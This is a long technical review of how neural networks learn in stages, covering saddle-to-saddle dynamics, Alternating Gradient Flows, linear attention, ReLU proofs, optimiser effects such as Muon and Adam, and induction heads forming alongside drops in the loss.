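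Networks with tanh neurons show why both parts of the argument are necessary. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons' weights become proportional early in training, as they do in a linear network. But doubling a tanh neuron's incoming weights doesn't double its output, so neurons with proportional weights get gradients that aren't proportional, and their weights need not stay proportional. The theory therefore makes no prediction for such a network after the first drop in the loss. A simulated network with the activation $z\tanh(z)$, which behaves like $z^2$ near zero, did gain neurons one at a time.

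### Alternating Gradient Flows

A theory of this kind should also predict when each drop in the loss happens and what the loss is afterwards. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) calculates both with an algorithm that approximates gradient flow in two-layer networks with small starting weights. The algorithm divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which produce nearly all of the output.

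Dormant neurons don't affect one another, because none of them changes the error noticeably. Each responds only to the error $r(x)$ that the active neurons leave behind. Its utility is the average product of this error and the neuron's own output,

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x;\theta_i)\, r(x)\big]$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for all the neuron's weights and $f_i$ for its contribution to the output. The utility is high if growth of this neuron would reduce the error quickly. Etiological theories of function need a quantity of this kind, which the total loss doesn't provide.

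The algorithm alternates between two steps. While the loss is flat, each dormant neuron turns its weights towards higher utility and grows at a rate that its utility sets:

$$\frac{d\lVert\theta_i\rVert}{dt} = \kappa\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert^{\kappa-1}\,\mathcal{U}_i$$

Here $\lVert\theta_i\rVert$ is the overall size of the neuron's weights, the utility is that of a neuron with the same direction and size one, and $\kappa$ is the number of small weights multiplied together, which is 2 for a ReLU neuron and 3 for a quadratic one. The jump time is when the first neuron reaches size one and becomes active. In the second step, all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new error, which gives the remaining dormant neurons new utilities. The dormant neurons keep the sizes and directions they had reached, so one that nearly became active in one round has a head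 start in the next.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has a utility of 0.5 and the second 0.25, and both start at a size of about 0.0014. The algorithm predicts jumps at times 6.6 and 13.1. Under gradient flow, the neurons reach size one slightly later, at 6.7 and 13.8, because a growing neuron reduces the error that drives it, and the approximation leaves out this reduction until the jump.

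Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, the algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing starting weights. They do this by showing that it gives the same saddles and jump times that *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* established. The proof assumes that the inputs have no accidental linear dependencies.

A unit can also become dormant again, even in this simple model. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and a third input equals $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise are independent and have unit variance. The third input has the strongest correlation with the output, so its unit activates first and settles at a coefficient of 2/3. Once the units for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are active, the best coefficient for the third input is zero, so its unit shrinks back to zero and the finished network doesn't show that it was ever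 active.

The simple order by singular value breaks down in two-layer linear networks when the inputs are correlated. The algorithm suggests that the next direction to grow is the strongest mode of the input-output correlations that the network hasn't yet fitted, and that training then stalls at the best solution of the new rank, which also depends on the correlations among the inputs. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow follows this sequence, and it did so closely in their simulations. It is still unknown whether the algorithm and gradient flow converge to each other in two-layer networks in general.

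### The order of waves in modular addition

One application is to modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. Kunin and colleagues represent the number $a$ by taking a template, a list of $p$ values arranged in a circle, and rotating it by $a$ places. The network receives two copies of the template, one rotated by $a$ places and the other by $b$, and has to output the template rotated by $a+b$. Any template is a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles around the circle, and the size of a wave's Fourier coefficient measures how much that wave contributes.

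Each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of both inputs. If its weights are waves of the same frequency, squaring multiplies one wave in $a$ by another in $b$, and the product contains a wave in $a+b$. The neuron's output also contains unwanted terms, but six neurons with suitably shifted waves are enough to cancel them.

Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights are pure waves at the template's strongest frequency, and that there are no other local maxima. Almost any random neuron that changes its weights to increase its utility therefore turns into a wave of that frequency. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of that frequency's Fourier coefficient. Once a group of neurons has learned the strongest wave, its frequency drops out of the utility, and the remaining neurons move towards the second strongest. The network therefore learns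 the waves in decreasing order of their coefficients, and each wave lowers the loss in proportion to its squared coefficient.

In a simulation with $p = 20$ and 18 hidden neurons, the template consisted of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. By the formula, learning them should remove about 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial loss. The network learned the waves in this order, at times and loss levels close to those of the algorithm.

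The derivation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a group of neurons activates together, although the algorithm activates them one at a time. The second is that neurons turn towards the best frequency instantly, so the formula for the jump time is only a lower bound. The second assumption could matter when two coefficients are close, because a head start can then outweigh the difference between them, as it does in the tensor model of Yarotsky and colleagues.

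Most earlier work on this task used one-hot inputs, for which the template is a single 1 followed by zeros and all its Fourier coefficients are equal. The size rule then gives no order, which fits the random order that Yarotsky and colleagues derived.

### Attention heads that learn regression

The exact results for attention are for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns match scores into proportions adding up to one. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained such layers to do linear regression in context. Each sequence contains examples $(x_n, y_n)$, where $y_n$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x_n$, followed by a new input $x$ whose $y$ the network must predict. The weights in the sum differ between sequences, so the network must work them out from the examples.

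In the version that Kunin and colleagues use, each head has a key vector $K_h$, a query vector $Q_h$ and a single value weight $V_h$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_h V_h \Big(\sum_n y_n\, (x_n\cdot K_h)\Big)(Q_h\cdot x)$$

The inner sum measures how strongly the examples' outputs vary with their inputs along the direction $K_h$. The last factor applies the result to the new input. Each such head can handle only one input direction.

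Many theoretical studies merge the key and query weights into a single matrix, so that one head can handle all directions. This changes how the network learns, even though both versions can end up computing the same function. When the weights are near zero, every entry of the merged matrix grows at a rate proportional to the value weight, which all the directions share. The directions therefore start growing quickly at the same time, and the loss drops abruptly, only once. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that the training dynamics of the merged version have only two fixed points.

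With separate keys and queries, growth along a direction depends on how far the key and query have already grown along it. Training has exponentially many fixed points and passes from saddle to saddle. Each time the loss drops, the network adds one principal component. Of the directions it doesn't yet use, this is the one along which the inputs vary most.

Kunin and colleagues derive the same sequence with their algorithm, along with the loss at each plateau. Suppose there are two independent inputs with variances 4 and 1, and each sequence has 100 examples. The loss starts at 2.5, falls to 0.54 when one head learns the first input, and falls to 0.07 when another learns the second. The maximum utility is proportional to the square of the variance, so it is 16 times as high for the first input. On the middle plateau, the network learns in context, but only about one of its two inputs. So even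 with the same data and the same final function, whether in-context learning appears all at once or in stages can depend on how the key and query weights are parameterized.

These calculations start with all weights at zero except those that appear in the formula, and only those weights change during training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve the training of a single linear attention head exactly for a finite number of training examples, and relate the solution to errors on training and new data. These results don't cover induction heads, which need a second attention layer.

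### A complete proof for ReLU networks

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, May 2026) gives the first complete proof that a standard nonlinear network gains units one at a time. It shows that a two-layer ReLU network activates one neuron at each saddle, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero. The proof covers all of training, until the network fits every training example.

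It works because the training inputs are at right angles and have length one. At the start, each neuron is active on a random subset of about half the training points. Its outgoing weight has a random sign that never changes, so it can help fit only the points in that subset whose labels have the same sign. Each neuron turns towards a combination of the points it can help fit, weighted by their labels. When it activates, it fits all of them at once and then stops changing.

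Suppose three points have labels 3, 4 and 1. One neuron responds to the first two points and another to the last two, and both have positive outgoing weights. During the first plateau, their growth rates are proportional to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ and $\sqrt{4^2+1^2} \approx 4.1$. If time is measured in units of the logarithm of one over the starting scale, the first neuron activates at time 0.6 and fits the first two points. By then, the second neuron is 82% of the way to activating on a logarithmic scale, but it has only the third point left to fit, so its growth rate drops from about 4.1 to 1. It activates at about 1.13. If it had only had the third point to fit from the start, it would have activated at time 3.

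The second neuron's growth before the first jump does not affect the network's output, but it determines when the next jump happens. The saddle reached after the first jump is not enough to calculate this time, because in the limit all dormant neurons are at zero there. Town and colleagues call this memory across saddles one of the main difficulties in their proof.

In a test with six neurons and 64 training points, the loss dropped at the times the theory predicted. The theory also describes the finished network. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining points with its sign, so the number of active neurons grows only logarithmically with the number of points. If the labels have bounded size, the sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the smallest that can fit the data.

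The proof requires enough neurons to cover all the points, which means at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of points. It also requires incoming and outgoing weights to start at equal size. The most restrictive assumption is that the inputs are at right angles to one another, since real images or sentences are often similar, and the number of such inputs can't exceed the number of dimensions. Town and colleagues suggest next trying inputs that interact weakly or form well-separated clusters.

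### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

For deeper networks with smooth activation functions, Rawal and DeWeese calculate how long the first plateau lasts. They let the first $r$ layers start with weights of scale $\varepsilon$, while the rest start at ordinary size. The time to escape grows as

$$t \sim \frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases}1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3\end{cases}$$

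where $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the correct output. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants left aside, the wait is about 5 units for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. A ten-layer network with only two small layers therefore follows the same law as a two-layer one.

In deep linear networks, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant during training. With a smooth activation $\sigma$, it drifts at a rate that depends on $z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$. For tanh, this expression is about $-\tfrac23 z^3$, which is only −0.0007 at $z = 0.1$. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the drift remains negligible until the network has escaped. They tested the formula for escape time on networks with one to six small layers, fitting one constant for each number of layers at the smallest starting scale. The formula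 then closely matched the escape times at the other scales.

The theory requires squared loss, a single output, an activation function that passes through zero with a positive slope, and $\Gamma > 0$. The law doesn't apply to a target such as $x^2$ with inputs symmetric around zero, because the target has no linear correlation with the input.

The result shows that as the network leaves the first saddle, it learns several features of the target together, in proportions fixed in advance. This is consistent with learning one unit at a time, because a deep network with small weights is nearly linear, and a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn. The features can separate only later, when the activation functions matter, and the theory does not cover that stage.

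### Attention that focuses and then spreads out

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analyse a one-layer transformer that includes softmax, learned token embeddings and cross-entropy loss. Its training text comes from a simple random process. The next token is either a repeat of the current one or a random draw in which one token is much more common than the others. From a small start, training goes through four stages:

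1. The embeddings and output weights grow along a single direction, which the token frequencies determine. The attention weights barely change, because the main term in their gradient is zero at the origin. The network arrives at a saddle where it predicts each token in proportion to its overall frequency.
2. The attention weights grow exponentially along the only unstable direction at this saddle. All tokens then attend more and more to the most common one.
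3. The stronger attention changes the embeddings in turn. The embedding of the common token and those of the rare tokens move in opposite directions, and the rare tokens attend less to the common one.
4. The embeddings grow in a new direction, which allows the network to tell the rare tokens apart.

The last stage depends on differences in frequency among the rare tokens. If they are all exactly equally common, training can stall at a point where nothing pushes the embeddings in a new direction. For three tokens, Chen and colleagues show that a small difference in frequency between the two rare ones creates an instability about as large as the difference. In their simulations, the cycle then repeated for the next most common token. They suggest that the same analysis applies to the remaining tokens, but they prove only separate stages of one cycle.

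The same small model showed a similar rise and fall when trained on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories. Attention first went to very common tokens, such as "the", "a" and the space character, and later moved away from them. A checkpoint from the second stage would therefore give a misleading picture of what attention does in the finished model. The analysis covers a single layer with one head and omits layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the residual stream.

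### What remains unproved for deep nonlinear networks

No one has yet proved that a deep nonlinear network goes through a full sequence of saddles. Martin and colleagues proved that the full sequence occurs in two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs, and Town and colleagues proved it for two-layer ReLU networks with orthogonal inputs. Even for deep linear networks, everything after the first jump is a conjecture.

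Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, come closest to describing the later saddles. They study deep networks in which scaling all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. At the saddles they consider, some hidden neurons have only zero weights. They prove that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights settle into a fixed direction without growing much. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle with a similar structure, and neurons that had stayed at zero remained there until training reached that saddle. They could not prove this. The theorem also doesn't show that training from a random start comes close enough to the second saddle for the theorem to apply there.

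Deeper networks also raise the question of which layer gains a unit at each step. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that directions separate in layers whose units depend linearly on their own weights, and that units separate in layers where this dependence is quadratic. Their simulations of three-layer networks and a small linear transformer fit this conjecture. In a transformer, information can also bypass a layer through the residual stream, so the network might become more complex by starting to use whole layers.

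Researchers also don't know whether the embedded solutions are the only places where training can stall. If they were, then at every plateau caused by a saddle, the network would be computing something a narrower network could compute, and researchers could look for that narrower network inside the larger one. But particular datasets may create other saddles unrelated to the number of units.

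## Tests of what sets the order of learning

Few of these networks have a proof that covers all of training, so researchers also test the theory with simulations. A loss curve with steps is weak evidence by itself, because the theory gives two reasons for steps. In linear networks, the modes of the data grow at different rates, while in linear attention, the heads start at different sizes and the largest outgrows the rest. Changing the width of the network or the strengths of the modes should therefore affect the two architectures differently, and Zhang and colleagues tried both changes.

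### Changing the width and the data

Each task had three modes, whose strengths followed a power law, $s_n \propto n^{-\kappa}$, and summed to one. With $\kappa = 1$, the strengths are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. With $\kappa = 0$, all three are about 0.33.

In the width test, $\kappa$ stayed at 1. Adding hidden neurons to a linear network barely changed its loss curve, as long as the network had enough neurons for all the modes. Every neuron contributes to every mode, so extra neurons only make each mode slightly larger at the start. If the weights start at about one millionth, going from 10 neurons to 100 shortens the time before each mode is learned by about 9%.

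Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus noticeably. Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.005 and grow according to $dv/dt = v^2$. They take off at times 100 and 200. Extra heads are extra draws from the same random distribution, and one of them might start at 0.009. It would take off at time 111, so the plateau after the first head would last 11 units instead of 100. (This ignores the change in the error once the first head has grown.)

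In the data test, the linear network had 100 neurons and the attention layer had 25 heads. At $\kappa = 0$, the linear network kept only its initial plateau, while the attention layer still had several, though they were shorter than before. In a linear network, the modes are learned at different times only because their singular values differ. With starting weights of 0.001, the earlier formula gives waiting times of 12.7, 25.3 and 38.0 for the three modes when $\kappa = 1$, and 20.7 for all three when $\kappa = 0$. Attention heads start at different sizes whatever the data, so they still start growing rapidly at different times.

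In earlier work on linear attention, Zhang, Singh and colleagues had found plateaus even with equal eigenvalues but left them unexplained, so the attention result is partly an explanation of a known finding. The comparison is still informative, because a theory that attributed every plateau to the data would hold for the linear network but not for attention.

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, using random batches of 64 images. The loss fell in two steps, and one singular value of the first-layer weights grew at each step. The third largest stayed close to zero. The plateau between the steps was longer for pairs of digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the singular value that determines the plateau's length is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. This test is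 more realistic than the synthetic tasks, although the weights still started at about one millionth.

Another simulation trained four-layer networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. These networks still learned in stages, and they learned faster when the connection skipped more layers. The skipped layers can stay near zero while the others grow, so a four-layer network whose connection skips two layers learns much like a two-layer one.

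### Changing the starting weights

When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the random starting weights in linear networks, the plateaus gradually shortened. At intermediate scales the plateaus were less distinct, but the networks still learned simpler solutions first, at least approximately. The order of learning is therefore less sensitive to the starting scale than the plateaus are.

Another test used large starting weights of low rank, with a small random perturbation added. These weights are far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold on which the network has too few effective units for the task. The loss fell exponentially at once, and plateaus and sigmoid drops appeared only afterwards. The network can immediately fit as much as the rank of the large weights allows, but the loss then plateaus until the perturbation grows along a missing mode.

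As far as Zhang and colleagues know, nobody had observed this pattern before, so it is a better test than explaining familiar curves. When they gave the weights exactly the rank that the task required, the loss fell in a single exponential drop. The network still ended with the low-rank solution normally associated with rich learning, much like the networks with large balanced weights that Braun and colleagues studied.

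### The lazy regime

Large random weights of full rank are far from all these manifolds, and the theory doesn't predict stages for them. Such networks usually learn in the lazy regime. Because their weights change so little in relative terms, the output is almost a linear function of the change:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and the gradient is that of the output, not the loss. How fast the network learns depends on the neural tangent kernel,

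$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

which measures how much a training step on the input $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In the lazy regime, this kernel hardly changes during training.

For the two-weight network that computes $abx$, the kernel is $a^2+b^2$ times the two inputs, and

$$\frac{d(ab)}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-ab)$$

If $a$ starts at 10 and $b$ at 0, the kernel factor $a^2+b^2$ rises only from 100 to 100.02 during training, and the error shrinks as $e^{-100t}$. The hidden neuron's response to the input changes by 0.005%, so the network has learned the task without learning a new feature. If both weights start at 0.01 instead, the factor rises from 0.0002 to 2, and most of the plateau is the time the kernel takes to grow.

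*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measured the change in the kernel in larger networks. In the lazy regime, the relative change was inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so the kernel of a network four times as wide changed half as much. The loss had a plateau only in the feature regime.

But width alone doesn't make a network lazy. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a careful choice of starting weights can make a narrow network lazy or keep an infinitely wide one from being lazy. An imbalance between the layers can also move a network between the regimes, and *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that this happens even when the overall scale is small.

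Lazy networks can also learn some parts of the target before others, but without saddles or plateaus. They are fastest to learn the parts that lie along the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvalues depend on the inputs and the starting weights, not on the labels. In the rich regime, the labels also affect learning speeds because they enter the input-output correlations. To tell the two regimes apart, an experimenter could change the labels while keeping the inputs fixed and see whether the learning speeds change.

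### Why tanh networks can miss the saddles

Starting with small weights doesn't guarantee the predicted stages either. For a tanh network, the difficulty comes after the first drop in the loss, as described in the previous section. If one tanh neuron has twice the incoming weight of another, and their weighted inputs are 0.2 and 0.1, its output is 1.98 times the other's, so together they do little that a single neuron couldn't. When the weighted inputs are 2 and 1, the ratio is only 1.27, and the pair can compute functions that one tanh neuron can't.

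The network therefore doesn't have to stall at the best one-neuron solution, because its neurons are no longer redundant by the time it gets close. Zhang and colleagues think tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle in general.

### Noise from random batches

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. The resulting noise might push a network off a saddle early or change which mode it learns next. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), using targets that usually had three modes, with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. Most of their networks had two or four layers, each a 12-by-12 weight matrix, and small initial weights. By default, each training step used a single new example, so the gradient noise was about as high as it gets in SGD.

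The networks still learned the strongest mode first and the weakest last. In a direct comparison on a six-layer network with five modes, SGD and ordinary gradient descent gave the same order and similar plateaus, but the modes took longer to learn with SGD.

The noise leaves the order intact because it contains the same factors as the gradient. Each example's gradient is a product of the remaining error and the weights of the other layers. Near the origin these weights are tiny, so the noise is tiny too. Once the network has learned a mode, the error is gone and the noise disappears with it. For balanced layers, separate modes and labels without noise, the variance that SGD adds to a mode's strength $u$ per unit of time is

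$$D = 2\beta L^2\,(s-u)^2\,u^{4(L-1)/L}$$

where $L$ is the number of weight matrices and $\beta$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. This peaks at half the final strength in a two-layer network and at 60% in a four-layer one. The noise along a mode is therefore a sign that the network is in the middle of learning it. In the experiments, the peak noise rose in proportion to the learning rate and fell in proportion to the batch size, as the formula implies.

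The formula treats SGD as a continuous random process, an approximation that predicts the order of learning better than its timing. In one comparison, the simulated continuous process learned all the modes in 30 units of time, while actual SGD took 200. The results on noise also may not extend to every model. Corlouer and colleagues cite work on diagonal linear networks in which noise leads to sparser solutions than gradient flow finds.

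### Muon and the order of learning

Changing the update rule has a much larger effect than adding noise. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the gradient of each weight matrix, averages it with recent ones, and makes the singular values of the result nearly equal before applying it. Take the matrix from the background section, with singular values of about 4.2 and 1.4:

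$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; 0.71\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the matrix on the left were a gradient, gradient descent would move the weights three times as far along the first mode as along the second. Both singular values of the matrix on the right are 1, so Muon would move the weights equally far along the two modes.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse a simplified version of Muon that makes the singular values of each update exactly equal and doesn't average over past gradients. In a two-layer linear network, the weights for every mode then grow at the same constant speed, however small they are. A mode's strength is the product of two weights, so it grows as $t^2$ and reaches its target $s$ at a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. The network passes through no intermediate saddles, and it finishes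 learning the weakest modes first.

For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, this reverses the order of learning under gradient descent. If the weights grow by one per unit of time, the network finishes separating the canary from the salmon at time 1, finishes separating animals from plants at 1.32, and finishes learning what all four have in common at 1.63. At time 1, it is 58% of the way to separating animals from plants. It also never predicts that salmon fly. Its output for whether salmon fly falls to −0.26 and then returns to zero, so the temporary error has the opposite sign from the one under gradient descent.

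*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that smaller modes finish first. It also points out that equal steps don't shrink as the network approaches the solution, so the weights oscillate around it until the learning rate is reduced.

In linear attention, simplified Muon trains all the heads at once instead of one after another. With long sequences, a head that handles an input direction of variance $\lambda$ needs its key, query and value weights to multiply to $1/\lambda$. All three grow at the same constant speed, so this takes a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. Heads that handle directions with more variance therefore still finish first. With variances of 4 and 1, the first head takes 0.63 times as long as the second.

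### How closely Muon equalises the modes

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be too expensive, so Muon uses a few rounds of an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration. Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, studies how the number of rounds affects early training. In the version that Long analyses, each round replaces a singular value $s$ of the scaled gradient by

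$$\tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$$

A very small singular value grows by at most a factor of 1.5 per round. Four rounds raise a value of 0.01 to about 0.05, whereas exact equalisation would raise it to 1. The rounds therefore strengthen weak modes, but these can still lag behind strong ones.

Long proves that the number of rounds can change the rank at which a network leaves the neighbourhood of the origin. The model is a network with quadratic neurons whose outgoing weights stay fixed at 1. One neuron starts at scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at the much smaller scale $\varepsilon^b$, with $b > 1$. A second direction joins the first during this early stage only if

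$$b < \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^K\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

where $K$ is the number of rounds and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the strengths of the two leading directions. If the second is half as strong as the first and $b = 1.5$, three rounds are enough and two are not.

With enough rounds, and under a further condition on the data, the network bypasses the first saddle that gradient flow approaches. Long constructs an example in which this takes four rounds. The proof relies on the neurons starting at unequal scales, and the case in which they all start at the same scale remains open. But the result shows that knowing a network was trained with Muon isn't enough to determine the order of learning, since the order also depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

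### What is lost with the order

Learning everything at once can change the finished network as well as the course of its training. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources, connected through a shared hidden layer. The task was the same for every pairing of input and output, but the network saw only 14 of the 49 pairings during training. With SGD, the network learned a hidden layer of approximately rank four, the minimum the task needs, and also gave correct answers for the 35 unseen pairings. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well, but its hidden layer had a higher rank and it failed on the unseen pairings.

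They found something similar with full Muon and a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. With SGD, it handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, but with Muon it did much worse on steps of −2.

Learning the strongest feature first isn't always an advantage. In a third experiment, every image of a handwritten digit also contained a pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon and did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better on those images. Which optimiser does better therefore depends on whether the strongest feature is the useful one.

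### Large models

Developers train large language models with Adam or Muon, starting from standard random weights and using noisy batches. DeepSeek-V4, for example, was trained with Muon, according to Dragutinović and colleagues. Noise seems to be the least serious departure from gradient flow for the theory, at least in linear networks. The optimiser is a bigger problem because the waiting times all arise from weights growing at a rate proportional to their size.

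Adam weakens this proportionality too. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can take a full step. If we approximate Adam by steps that use only the sign of the gradient, the two weights that took 6.9 units of time to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1 grow at a constant speed. Starting them ten times smaller then adds almost no time, whereas under gradient flow it adds 2.3 units.

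*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this. After fine-tuning on small colour images, networks trained with Adam had fewer and weaker directions of downward curvature than networks trained with SGD, a sign that they had moved further from saddles. But this comparison of escape from saddles doesn't establish the order in which Adam learns features.

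Standard starting weights are also larger than the theory assumes, but that doesn't make large models lazy. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) argues that the rich regime probably describes practical networks better, because they learn features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) similarly notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Large models may therefore be in the intermediate range, where simpler solutions still tend to come first but the plateaus are short or absent.

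The starting scale may also affect the trained network less in practice than in the theory. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights at 25 scales. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting scale to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, didn't reduce the spread. With Adam or Muon, the spread was only about 4 percentage points.

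SGD could also erase the difference when it used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and altered copies of the training images. The spread then fell to zero and accuracy rose to 94.2%. But these results concern final accuracy, and networks that end up equally accurate could have learned things in different orders. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. With it, larger starting weights mainly make each training step smaller relative to the weights, instead of making the output larger as in the linear theory.

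### What simulations can establish

A simulation can refute a theory of training and check approximations that a derivation leaves unproved. For example, the waiting-time formulas drop small terms and let the starting weights go to zero, and a run with finite starting weights shows whether these approximations matter. Simulations can also separate causes that normally occur together, as the tests with equal singular values did. Simulations provide most of the evidence for deeper networks, where Kumar and Haupt still list the full sequence of saddles as an open problem.

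The order in which a deployed model learns can't by itself establish that the model meets the theory's conditions. Suppose a language model learns common grammatical patterns before rare ones. Proportional growth from small weights would produce this order, but so could a fixed kernel in the lazy regime, or more frequent exposure to the common patterns. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the model during training. They could check whether small weights grow in proportion to their size, how much the kernel changes, and whether a narrower network could compute the same function during a plateau.

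Training the same large model with different optimisers would be a more direct test, but plain SGD, the optimiser closest to the theory, is the hardest to use on the models that people most want to explain. Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train large models with it, because it becomes unstable.

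## What it shows when a circuit and a drop in the loss appear together

Researchers who can't choose a large model's optimiser can still save checkpoints during training and look for a circuit that forms just as the loss drops. This timing alone doesn't show that the circuit caused the drop. The best-known example of such a circuit is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and rated the strength of their evidence separately for small and large models.

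### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The small models had one to six layers, some with only attention heads and others also with hidden neurons. The six full-scale models ranged from 13 million weights in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The researchers trained each model once. At each checkpoint, they measured in-context learning and gave every head a prefix-matching score, the average share of its attention that follows the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

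Both measures rose sharply in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models). Before the window, the loss at the 500th token was lower than at the 50th by less than 0.15. Afterwards it was lower by about 0.4, which means the later token typically got about 1.5 times as much probability. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. The total loss also had a small bump, the only place where its fall sped up instead of slowing down. One-layer models, which can't form the usual induction circuit, had no bump and very little in-context learning.

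On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from the context would produce this particular mistake. That makes the mistake more specific evidence of copying than the improvement, which many mechanisms could cause.

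For the small models, Olsson and colleagues also had causal evidence. They switched off heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads. They also trained models with a "smeared key", in which each position's key is a mixture of its own key and the preceding one:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

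Here $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the preceding token without using an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual.

They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and their ratings reflect this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with hidden neurons | Large |
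|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They rated the shared window on its own as only medium evidence, even for the smallest models.

### Other explanations for a shared window

Something else may have caused both changes. Perhaps the network learns at this point to use one layer's output in a later layer. Induction heads need this ability, but so do many other possible mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads available for other mechanisms. The smeared-key result is some evidence against it, since a one-layer model can't pass output from one layer to another. But smearing the keys gives a head information about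 the preceding token, which it could also use for purposes other than induction.

The training set-up is another possible common cause. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the window in the small models. Small models trained on books alone showed the same pattern, so a peculiar stretch of data is unlikely to explain it.

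A third structure might also form in the window and cause part of the drop in the loss. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which induction heads and heads that track grammatical relations specialised at about the same time. In their six-layer attention-only model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that wasn't an induction head and whose function they couldn't identify. It developed in the second half of training, yet switching it off had much the same effect on predictions as undoing the changes of the window.

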